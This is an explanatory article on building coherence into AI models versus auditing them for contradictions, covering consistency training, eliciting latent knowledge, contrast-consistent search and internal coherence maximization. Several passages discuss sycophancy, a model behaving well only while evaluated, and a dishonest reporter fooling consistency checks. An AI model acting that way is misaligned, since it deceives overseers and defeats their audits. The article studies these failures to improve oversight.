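# Building coherence into AI systems versus auditing them for incoherence

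## What coherence is, and where it can be built in or checked

Coherence, or consistency, is agreement among a system's answers to related questions. A chatbot that answers yes to both "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Is this mushroom poisonous?" is incoherent, and a reader can tell without knowing anything about mushrooms. Coherence appeals to people who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems because they can check it without an answer key. They can design or train a system so that its answers agree, or they can allow disagreement and look for contradictions afterwards. The choice matters for misalignment, in which a system pursues aims or follows habits that its developers or users did not intend, such as flattery, deception or gaming a test. A contradiction may be the only outward sign of such a habit, and a method that removes the contradiction may leave the habit in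 place.

### From a prompt to an answer

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in their example assigns 44% to "all" and 33% to "the". It selects "all", adds it to the text and computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 77%. By repeating these steps, a model can write a sentence, an essay or a computer program.

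Each step begins with a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to each score and dividing each result by the total. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with three candidates to follow "The dog chased". The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, add up to 11.22, so the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, and the system picks a word at random with those probabilities. Developers can sharpen or flatten the distribution by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86 (the paper rounds this to 0.90), and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50.

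The three probabilities sum to 1 because the formula divides by their total, but the formula does not constrain probabilities across prompts. If a user asks in one conversation whether a claim is true and in another whether it is false, the model computes the two distributions separately. Random sampling adds more inconsistency. When "yes" has a probability of 0.7, two draws from the same prompt disagree 42% of the time. Answers can still differ when the random draws are fixed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the same visible request can reach the model with different retrieved documents or stored memories, and that the way a provider batches requests on its servers can shift the probabilities slightly.

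Ordinary training does not directly close the gap either. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that learns to continue "When driving, it is not safe to drink" with "alcohol". Nothing in the training objective explicitly requires "alcohol" to become unlikely when the "not" is removed. They tested twelve models on facts and their negations, where a word that fits one sentence should not fit the other, and the models beat a chance baseline on only 16% to 23% of the examples. The models were fairly small (270 million to 14 billion parameters) and tested on raw next-token prediction, so the result shows how far that objective falls short but is a poor guide to how a current assistant answers.

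A model's answers can also be incoherent because it never made the choice they depend on. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models were told to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Separate copies of the conversation then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. If a model had settled on a number, the ten probabilities of "yes" would have summed to 1. The sum was 0 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and 0.03 for o4-mini. An earlier GPT-4o came close, at 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. These models are old, but the mechanism is easy to see. The copies shared only a text in which no number appeared, so the separate answers had no common choice to agree with.

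### Logic, probability and irrelevant changes

Logical coherence is the absence of contradiction. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that says a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but answers no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

Probabilistic coherence extends this requirement to degrees of belief. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to 1, as must those of any full set of mutually exclusive possibilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, checked the first rule on Qwen3.8-27B, a model with publicly available weights, using 480 pairs of questions of the form "is the label X?" and "is the label not X?". The sum of the two probabilities of "yes" differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model answered no to both questions in 196 pairs. The researchers had rescaled "yes" and "no" to sum to 1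 within each question, so the error came entirely from inconsistency between questions. The error fell to 0.122 when the model wrote its probabilities out as numbers, so the measured incoherence evidently depends partly on how the tester obtains the probabilities.

Frontier models now pass such simple checks almost everywhere, so Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a harder identity, the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z is some hidden fact. In one item, X is the closure of a textile plant, and z is whether a newspaper reporting on it is careful. If the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 when it is careful and 0.374 when it is not, then the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the models for each component in a separate call. The direct answers of GPT-6.1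 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within about 2 percentage points, on average, of the totals implied by their own components. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger gaps, equal in average size. GLM's gaps mostly varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink them, whereas Gemini's persisted across wordings.

Invariance means that an irrelevant change to the prompt doesn't change the answer. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, violates invariance, as when a model changes its answer to an arithmetic problem to match the user's stated opinion. Someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that depends on the question. A user's age is irrelevant to the boiling point of water, for example, but matters a great deal to the right dose of a medicine.

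### What a coherent system can still get wrong

Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of a dry day every morning is coherent and calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

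A forecaster can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose half the days are wet, and a forecaster always gives 50% to "it will rain" but consults a good barometer before giving 90% or 10% to "it will stay dry". Each set of forecasts is calibrated on its own, but the two probabilities for a given day add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1. Li and colleagues make the same point with a system that rates a claim 70% likely to be supported and, when the question is reversed, 60% likely to be unsupported. Averages over many cases can miss this inconsistency.

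Coherence is also different from accuracy. A liar with a well-rehearsed alibi can give answers that all fit together and are all false. Language models can have the reverse problem, with answers that are mostly correct but contradict each other. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 families of five questions, each with one original and four logical or grammatical rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the originals correctly but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The family score also depends on accuracy, since all five answers must be correct, but the model got so few originals wrong that nearly all the failing families must contain a contradiction. Having the model reason for longer raised the family score to 85.4% but lowered accuracy on the originals to 96.0%, so coherence and accuracy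 can move in opposite directions.

Coherence also does not imply alignment. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, point out that a model can be consistently sycophantic or deceptive just as it can be consistently helpful. A shopping assistant that favours its maker's products whoever asks and however they ask would pass every test of invariance. Coherence checks detect errors through disagreement between answers, so they miss an error that recurs when a tester repeats the question, rewords it or moves it to another context.

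### Where developers can intervene

If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the total is 0.3 too high, because the two should sum to 1. Developers can deal with this excess at four stages, and a tester can measure it at a fifth.

| Stage | What happens to the 0.7 and the 0.6 | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | The developer offers both options in one question, and softmax makes their shares sum to 1 | Options inside a single prompt |
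| Decoding (the choice of tokens) | A filter blocks or discards answers that break the rule | Answers that the filter handles together |
| Training objective | A penalty on the excess changes the model's parameters | Prompts similar to those in training, with no guarantee |
| Repair | A program replaces the finished answers with a pair that sums to 1 | Answers that the program collects before release |
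| Audit | The tester records the excess and leaves the answers as they are | Any answers that the tester thinks to compare |

The first four are forms of structural enforcement, which means they make outputs coherent or push them toward coherence. The audit only observes outputs, which makes it less useful to someone who needs usable numbers today but more useful for finding out what is wrong with the model.

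The trade-off is clearest with repair. Dividing both numbers by 1.3 gives 0.54 and 0.46; subtracting 0.15 from each gives 0.55 and 0.45. Both results are coherent, but neither uses evidence about which of the original answers was wrong. If 0.7 was the right probability for the claim, the repair has made a correct answer worse. It has also reduced the residual, the size of the disagreement, to zero, so an auditor needs the raw output from before the repair to detect the problem. If the model has been trained to be coherent, even that raw output is unavailable unless the developer has kept the earlier version of the model.

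### One relation, used as a target or as a test

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a common notation for these methods. They argue that developers mostly specify a model's behaviour one prompt at a time, and that many failures are visible only when answers to different prompts are compared. They propose a consistency function, φ, which scores a set of prompts and their answers, giving a higher score the better the answers fit together. In its simplest form, φ equals −1 when a relation R holds among the prompts but a relation S fails among the answers, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, R holds when the prompts ask the same thing and differ only in the preference the user reveals, and S holds when the answers mean the same thing.

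Let L(θ) be the ordinary training score of a model with parameters θ, and let E[φ] be the average of φ over the model's answers. Pres and colleagues describe three ways to add the relation:

- As a hard constraint, the developer maximises L(θ) over only those models for which E[φ] = 0.
- As a soft penalty, the developer maximises L(θ) + λE[φ], where λ sets how much ordinary performance to give up for agreement.
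- By projection, the developer finds the distribution of answers that satisfies the relation and lies closest to the model's own, then moves the model towards it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution departs from another.

Hard constraints rarely provide a gradient for training, so in practice developers enforce them during generation by discarding answers that break the rule. The soft penalty suits reinforcement learning, with φ as the reward. Developers usually approximate projection by sampling many answers, keeping the sets whose answers agree, and training on those. Without any of these steps, φ is only a test. The tester averages it over the unmodified model's answers, using a program, a person or another language model to judge each set.

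A relation that makes a fair test of coherence can still have side effects as a training target. Richardson and colleagues compute the probability that a model's predictions satisfy a logical formula, and note that the negative logarithm of this score can serve as a training loss. For the formula "exactly one of these two is true", treating the 0.7 and the 0.6 as independent gives a score of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. A model that answers 0.5 and 0.5 is perfectly coherent but scores only 0.5, because a score of 1 requires certainty that one statement is true and the other false. Training on this score would therefore push a model towards confidence as well as coherence. Richardson and colleagues do not train models on it at scale.

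The function also doesn't specify which answer should change. In an example from *Self-CTRL* (2026), a method for training models to describe their own behaviour correctly, a model's stated rule fails to predict that it will comply with a request. Training can make the two match by teaching the model to refuse or by relaxing the rule until it predicts compliance. Either way, φ is high. If the request was harmful, teaching the model to refuse makes the misbehaviour rarer, while relaxing the rule leaves it just as common but accurately described.

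Pres and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy φ in a degenerate way, by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They would counter this by also rewarding helpful, specific answers or by limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point. They do not ask for perfectly consistent models, and they grant that enforcing consistency may make a model less flexible on tasks where a good answer depends on context. They leave open the empirical question of when the result is a robust model and when it is a harmfully rigid one.

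Their most serious concession is about safety. Strong pressure for consistency might favour a stable internal representation of the system itself, which could help the system recognise when it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends. They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain once the constraints span a rich enough set of situations. That set would have to include unwatched conduct, because a system that misbehaves only when nobody is watching violates only the constraints that compare watched with unwatched conduct. Unwatched conduct is also what developers find hardest to collect.

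For each mechanism, then, we need to ask whether it makes misalignment rarer, harder to see or easier to see. Africa and Mani measure the change in frequency. By their test, a procedure suppresses misalignment if the share of misaligned outputs falls by more than a set margin, and amplifies it if the share rises by more than that margin. To measure visibility, we also need to count how many misaligned outputs are exposed. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are misaligned and that contradictions expose 60 of them. After the developer applies a coherence method, 90 are misaligned and contradictions expose 20. A developer who counts only the exposed cases will report that misalignment fell by two-thirds, when it actually fell by a tenth and the share of misaligned answers that escape notice rose from 40% to 78%.

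## When agreement between answers is evidence of honesty or truth

Agreement is evidence of honesty only if an honest system is more likely to produce it than a dishonest one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, 20% of them misaligned, and runs a consistency audit, which searches each model's answers for contradictions. The audit flags 60% of the misaligned models and 10% of the rest.

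| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not misaligned | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 flagged models, 120 are misaligned, so a flag raises the probability of misalignment from 20% to 60%. Of the 800 that pass, 80 are misaligned, so a pass lowers it to 10%. Suppose the developer then adds a program that rewrites every model's answers until they agree. All 1,000 models now pass, but 200 are still misaligned, so a pass leaves the probability at 20%. The models are no worse than before, but a developer who still takes a pass to mean a 10% probability of misalignment will underestimate the risk by half.

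In general, a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by the pass rate of misaligned models divided by the pass rate of the others. Here that ratio is 0.4/0.9, or 0.44, and after the repair it is 1. It could even exceed 1 if deceptive models kept to a prepared story while honest ones openly revised their answers. Testers can't deduce the ratio, so they have to measure it on models whose alignment they already know, such as model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a known form of misalignment). There is some direct evidence for truth, as opposed to honesty. Potash found that when a frontier model's probabilities stayed incoherent across wordings, that incoherence signaled error.

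### What repair discards and what training changes

The general form of the argument is the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let M stand for whether a model is misaligned, Y for its raw output and Z for the output after repair. The mutual information I(M;Y) is the average amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about M. If a program computes Z from Y, with no other access to M, then

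I(M;Z) ≤ I(M;Y).

In the example, uncertainty about a model's alignment starts at 0.72 bits. Auditing the model's raw output reduces it by 0.15 bits, while auditing the repaired output doesn't reduce it at all.

Repair loses no information about M if an auditor can still work out from Z whatever in Y bore on M, but the usual repairs don't allow that. Dividing by the total, as before, turns one model's 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.54 and 0.46, but it turns another model's 0.35 and 0.30 into the same pair. The first model may tend to agree with whatever the question suggests, and the second may doubt everything, but an auditor can't tell them apart from the repaired numbers.

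A repair program can still improve the answers, for example by consulting an encyclopedia and replacing a false claim with a true one. This adds information about the world but not about the model. The inequality also stops applying if the program uses separate evidence about the model, such as training records.

Developers can avoid the loss by saving the raw output, since Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about M as Y does alone. Training, however, produces a new model, with a new M and a new Y, rather than processing old answers, so the inequality places no limit on how the new pair compares with the old one. Suppose that training leaves the same 200 models misaligned but teaches all 1,000 to avoid contradictions, so that the audit now flags 6% of the misaligned models and 1% of the rest. Of the 980 that pass, 188 are misaligned, or 19%. Saving the new raw output wouldn't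 help, and a flag on a stored copy of the earlier model is evidence about the current one only to the extent that the habit survived training.

### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have long argued about whether agreement is a sign of truth. Coherentists hold that the way our beliefs fit together justifies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (Olsson, 2003) traces a favourite analogy to C. I. Lewis (1946), in which testimonies that agree lead a court to a verdict that none of them would support alone. Lewis called a set of claims "congruent" if each is more probable given all the others. For example, "John was at the scene of the robbery", "John owns the type of gun the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" are congruent, although none follows logically from the other two.

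An invented example with ten equally likely suspects shows why the analogy has force. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty rises from 10% to 40%. If a second, independent witness also names Smith, it rises to 80%, because two mistaken witnesses would seldom name the same innocent man. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* similarly observes that agreement among liars would be rather surprising.

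If the second witness copies the first, their reports are no longer independent and the probability stays at 40%. It stays at 10% if both draw names from a hat, however well they agree, because neither witness is then credible. Lewis argued that coherence cannot raise the probability of truth unless the witnesses have some credibility to begin with.

Two standard objections to coherentism rely on this dependence. The isolation objection is that agreement within a system of beliefs is no evidence about the world outside it. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, we can conceive of others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. Olsson notes that most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience.

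A more coherent set of claims need not be more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are credible and independent. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved versions of this result. For example, two sets of three claims might each have a 10% chance of being entirely true. In the first set, there is a 90% chance that exactly two claims are false. In the second, there is a 30% chance that exactly one claim is false and a 60% chance that all three are. Three independent witnesses then each vouch for a different claim in a set. If each witness is a fifth as likely to vouch for a false claim as for a true one, the probability that the whole set is true rises to 74% for the first set and 61% for the second. If each witness is four-fifths as likely, the probabilities are 14.8% and 15.5%, so the second set is now more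 likely to be true. A coherence score computed from the claims alone cannot rank the two sets correctly in both cases.

Agreement between a language model's answers is weak evidence that they are true, because the answers are far from independent. Each sample uses a separate random draw, but the same parameters produce them all, so a misconception in the parameters will recur across samples. Even different models share some of their errors. A program that forces a second answer to match the first removes any remaining independence by making the second a copy.

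### A reporter that says what people would believe

The Alignment Research Center posed the problem for machine learning in a form that many researchers still use. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes certain actions. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake image of it. To forecast that image, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering internally, and the developers want the reporter to disclose it.

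Christiano and colleagues contrast two reporters. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and outputs that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and outputs that the diamond is safe. If the developers train only on questions that people can answer correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores.

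One remedy in the report is to penalise inconsistency across different inputs. Suppose that two plans involve nearly the same actions and nearly the same footage, but the tampering is obvious to a viewer in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably simulating a viewer. A dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of comparisons, any of which the developers might make, so honesty might be the policy that requires the least computation.

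Christiano and colleagues then argue against their own remedy. A dishonest reporter can try to pass whatever consistency checks a person is able to apply. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, and people choose among consistent stories partly by other standards, such as simplicity. The effort needed to cheat depends mostly on the human's picture of the world, while the effort of honest translation may grow with the size of the predictor, so cheating could take less effort than honesty when the predictor is large enough. They call this argument far from watertight and leave open the possibility that some check gives honesty a large advantage.

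*ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, describes another way to cheat. It considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a direct translator's answers should. But a dishonest reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage, and then describe that world. Its answers then vary with the state and can still agree with one another perfectly.

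Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the central worry in two theorems. The first covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in situations that training leaves out. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of an honest one. The second shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent will reproduce the evaluator's verdicts. Both theorems assume that training rewards whatever the evaluator judges to be true. A penalty on contradictions could separate honest agents from those that repeat the evaluator's beliefs if those beliefs contradicted one another, but not if they are coherent, because an agent that repeats coherent beliefs is coherent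 too.

### Searching for truth through negation

Researchers have also looked for agreement inside a model, where a dishonest answer might leave no trace. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, start from the idea that truth has a structure that few other features of a model share: a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute, for each text. It subtracts the average activation for the "yes" texts and for the "no" texts, so that the final word itself doesn't give the pair away. A small classifier called a probe then converts the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two texts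 are true. Training adjusts the probe, leaving the model alone, to minimise the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises incoherence and the second penalises hedging. A pair of 0.7 and 0.6 has a loss of 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.45. A pair of 0.5 and 0.5 is coherent but still has a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of only 0.0025. Training uses no labels for which answers are right. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so for their tests Burns and colleagues used the reading that gave the higher accuracy.

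Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one label. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. A more suggestive result came from starting prompts with wrongly answered questions, which can lead a model to keep answering wrongly. This cut UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). CCS seemed to be detecting something that the model's output did not express.

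*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probe can minimize the loss function without tracking truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter q, coded 1 or 0. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − h]² = 0. One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is 0 as well. A probe that outputs yes for exactly the questions containing a q therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. This result is a formal version of the alternative systems objection. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives an arbitrary set of verdicts at the same loss.

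The theorems prove that such probes exist, but they don't show that training will find them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the researchers replaced the added words with the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion of the film instead of the review's.

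In a subtler test, Alice disliked capitalism, so she gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, but she stated no view on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes followed the answer she would have given. The probes may have been tracking her beliefs, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that simpler explanations are possible. In the film test, for example, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether two words in the prompt matched.

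CCS also agreed closely with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and doesn't use negation consistency. Much of CCS's success therefore probably came from the paired texts and from truth being prominent in the benchmark data. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) supports this reading by tracing much of the variation in CCS's performance to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one respect. It also offers a way to calculate how well a dataset isolates a single feature. Testers can use this calculation to identify unsuitable data, but a cleanly isolated feature could still be Alice's opinion.

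### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asks for a richer kind of agreement. The aim is to label a set of examples as true or false with no human help and then train a model on the labels. ICM scores a whole set of labels at once:

U = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions).

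Mutual predictability is the sum, over all examples, of the log probability that a pretrained model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single concept. The contradiction count uses simple rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The search typically starts from eight random labels. At each step the algorithm picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, resolves any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves (or occasionally if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck).

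Wen and colleagues compared the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels with that of CCS probes and of models trained on labels from people or answer keys.

| Task | ICM | CCS | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% (answer key) |
| Recognising true answers where misconceptions are common | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% (answer key) |
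| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) |

On a fourth task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, while human annotators reached 60%. This matters for the human simulator problem because a method that could only reproduce the annotators' guesses would not have beaten them by 20 points.

Logical consistency contributed less to ICM's results than the method's name suggests. When Wen and colleagues dropped the contradiction rules, results on the misconceptions task became only moderately worse. The rules were crucial on the helpfulness task, where the search nearly always gave every example the same label without them. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability matters most. They also designed a task to defeat the method, in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned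 the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

ICM's labels made better training data than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's remaining errors fit that understanding too, and a check for agreement would miss them.

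*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours under the pretrained model, and proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generated the data. On this account the full pipeline is semi-supervised, because the model has already learned about the world in pretraining. This is Lewis's condition that witnesses need some initial credibility, which here comes from pretraining. The theory gives less reassurance where the training text is wrong or where the makers most need to check the model.

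The benchmarks may also have been easy for these methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets in which a feature other than truth was prominent. They tested CCS and a variant of ICM that needs less compute, though not ICM itself, on Llama 3.1 models. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem cut most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. None of the unsupervised methods reliably identified malicious computer commands after training on data in which at least 99% of the examples were safe, as might well be the case in real monitoring data.

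Canavan and colleagues warn that these failures can go unnoticed. Developers most want unsupervised methods where they have no correct labels, and without labels they cannot tell that the method has identified the wrong concept.

### When a guarantee is worth more than the evidence

A developer may still be right to give up evidence in exchange for a safer system. Suppose, in the example of 1,000 models, that a new design makes every model pass the audit but also cuts the share of misaligned models from 20% to 5%. A model that passes now has a 5% probability of being misaligned, compared with 10% under the original design, and the developer doesn't have to discard 200 models. A design that makes the audit uninformative is still better than auditing the original models and keeping those that pass, if it brings misalignment below 10%.

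Some designs guarantee coherence in a particular behaviour. For example, if a program deletes the user's stated opinion before a question reaches the model, the answer cannot depend on that opinion, and no audit is needed to confirm it. The guarantee covers only what the program deletes. A model that infers the user's politics from spelling or tone can still flatter the user.

Where the guarantee is less direct, the developer needs another reason to believe the 5%, because the audit gives the same result whether the true figure is 5% or 20%. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to provide one for a system that states the hidden factors behind its predictions in plain language and assigns probabilities to them. A rationale that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must break the probability rules connecting the statements, so training penalises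 it. The paper claims only a partial answer to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and only for knowledge that the model can put into words. Friedl and colleagues say their theorems also apply to non-agentic predictors, so the case for this design depends on whether its penalties make training favour an honest predictor over one that has learned a coherent imitation of its evaluators.

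## Normalised outputs: probabilities and preference scores on one scale

The simplest way to build coherence into a system is to divide by a total. Given scores z₁, …, zₖ for k options, softmax gives option i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)].

Each probability is above 0, the k probabilities sum to 1, and an option with a higher score gets a higher probability. These properties hold for any scores, including those of an untrained network that outputs random numbers, so a tester learns nothing about the model by checking that the probabilities sum to 1.

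Softmax keeps only the differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(c), which cancels. Scores of (2, 1, 0) and (−8, −9, −10) both become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax discards the overall level of the scores, which researchers summarise as the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials (2.4 in the first case and −7.6 in the second). One can read this level as the total evidence for the listed options. If a developer asks a model whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Melbourne, the two probabilities have to sum to 1, although the capital is Canberra. Low scores for both cities might have warned the developer, but the probabilities don't show them.

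### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Work on image classifiers drew attention to the problem. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed that ReLU networks are almost always highly confident about inputs far from their training data. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into 0. They are piecewise linear, so if we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one linear piece. There, the gap between two scores generally grows in proportion to the multiplier. A gap of 2 gives the leading class odds of about 7 to 1 over its rival, and a gap of 20 gives odds of nearly 500 million to 1.

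Hein and his co-authors responded with a training technique that forces low confidence on inputs far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the softmax and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

Another response is to recover the level that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) defines the energy of an input as the negative of the log-sum above, so familiar inputs should have low energy. In one of its examples, a classifier gave a confidence of 1.0 to an image of the kind it was trained on and 0.99 to a house number from an unrelated dataset. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. The paper also shows that the logarithm of the softmax confidence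 equals the energy plus the highest score, and adding that score cancels the information about level that the energy carries. For the scores (2, 1, 0) the sum is −2.41 + 2 = −0.41, and for (−8, −9, −10) it is 7.59 − 8 = −0.41.

However, ordinary classifier training does not determine the overall level of the scores, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities and stays the same if 10 is added to every score. Energy helps only if training raises the scores of familiar inputs, which testers have to check. Energy also measures familiarity rather than truth, so a common misconception could look familiar. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) still gives overconfident softmax scores as the reason for using energy.

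Overconfidence is still a problem in 2026 in models that read text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested thresholds above which software accepts a model's answer without review. Thresholds set on clean text fell short of their promised reliability on noisy text, and a single typo could change a decision even when the stated probability was 0.9999. Training on noisy text improved accuracy on noisy text without reducing it on clean text. Outside users of some of these models can't use energy scores, because the provider releases only the normalised probabilities.

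### Models that return probabilities in place of text

The models in that test are typed decision models. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines one as a model that takes a text or record and questions whose possible answers the caller has listed, and returns a probability for each answer and no prose. TypeSafe AI released the first commercial example, Jev, on 15 September 2026. *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes its three kinds of question: yes/no, a choice among named options, and a score on a scale. Such models suit software that acts on numbers, for example by deleting a comment when the probability that it is abusive exceeds 0.5.

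TypeSafe promises in its documentation that Jev never makes type errors, meaning it never returns an answer outside the list. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) points out that this follows from how the output is constructed and is not evidence that the decisions are good. The paper found that these models tend to follow an option's name even when its definition means something else. The output is valid even when this reverses the decision, so a type check can't catch the error.

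Li and colleagues tested whether Jev's answers to separate questions were consistent. They used 160 items, 100 about whether one sentence follows from another and 60 about what a medical abstract supports, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They also asked one question per item that offered a choice of all three labels. The "applies" and "does not apply" questions formed 480 negation pairs, on which they compared Jev with the two ways of reading Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities described earlier.

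| System | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 pairs | 1 pair |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 pairs | 196 pairs |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probabilities written as numbers | 0.122 | 47 pairs | 10 pairs |

Jev did best, though its average error was about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. It did worse on the three labels. Their separate yes/no probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Jev's average probability per label was 0.38, slightly above the one third a coherent system would give, and adding the three labels together triples that excess.

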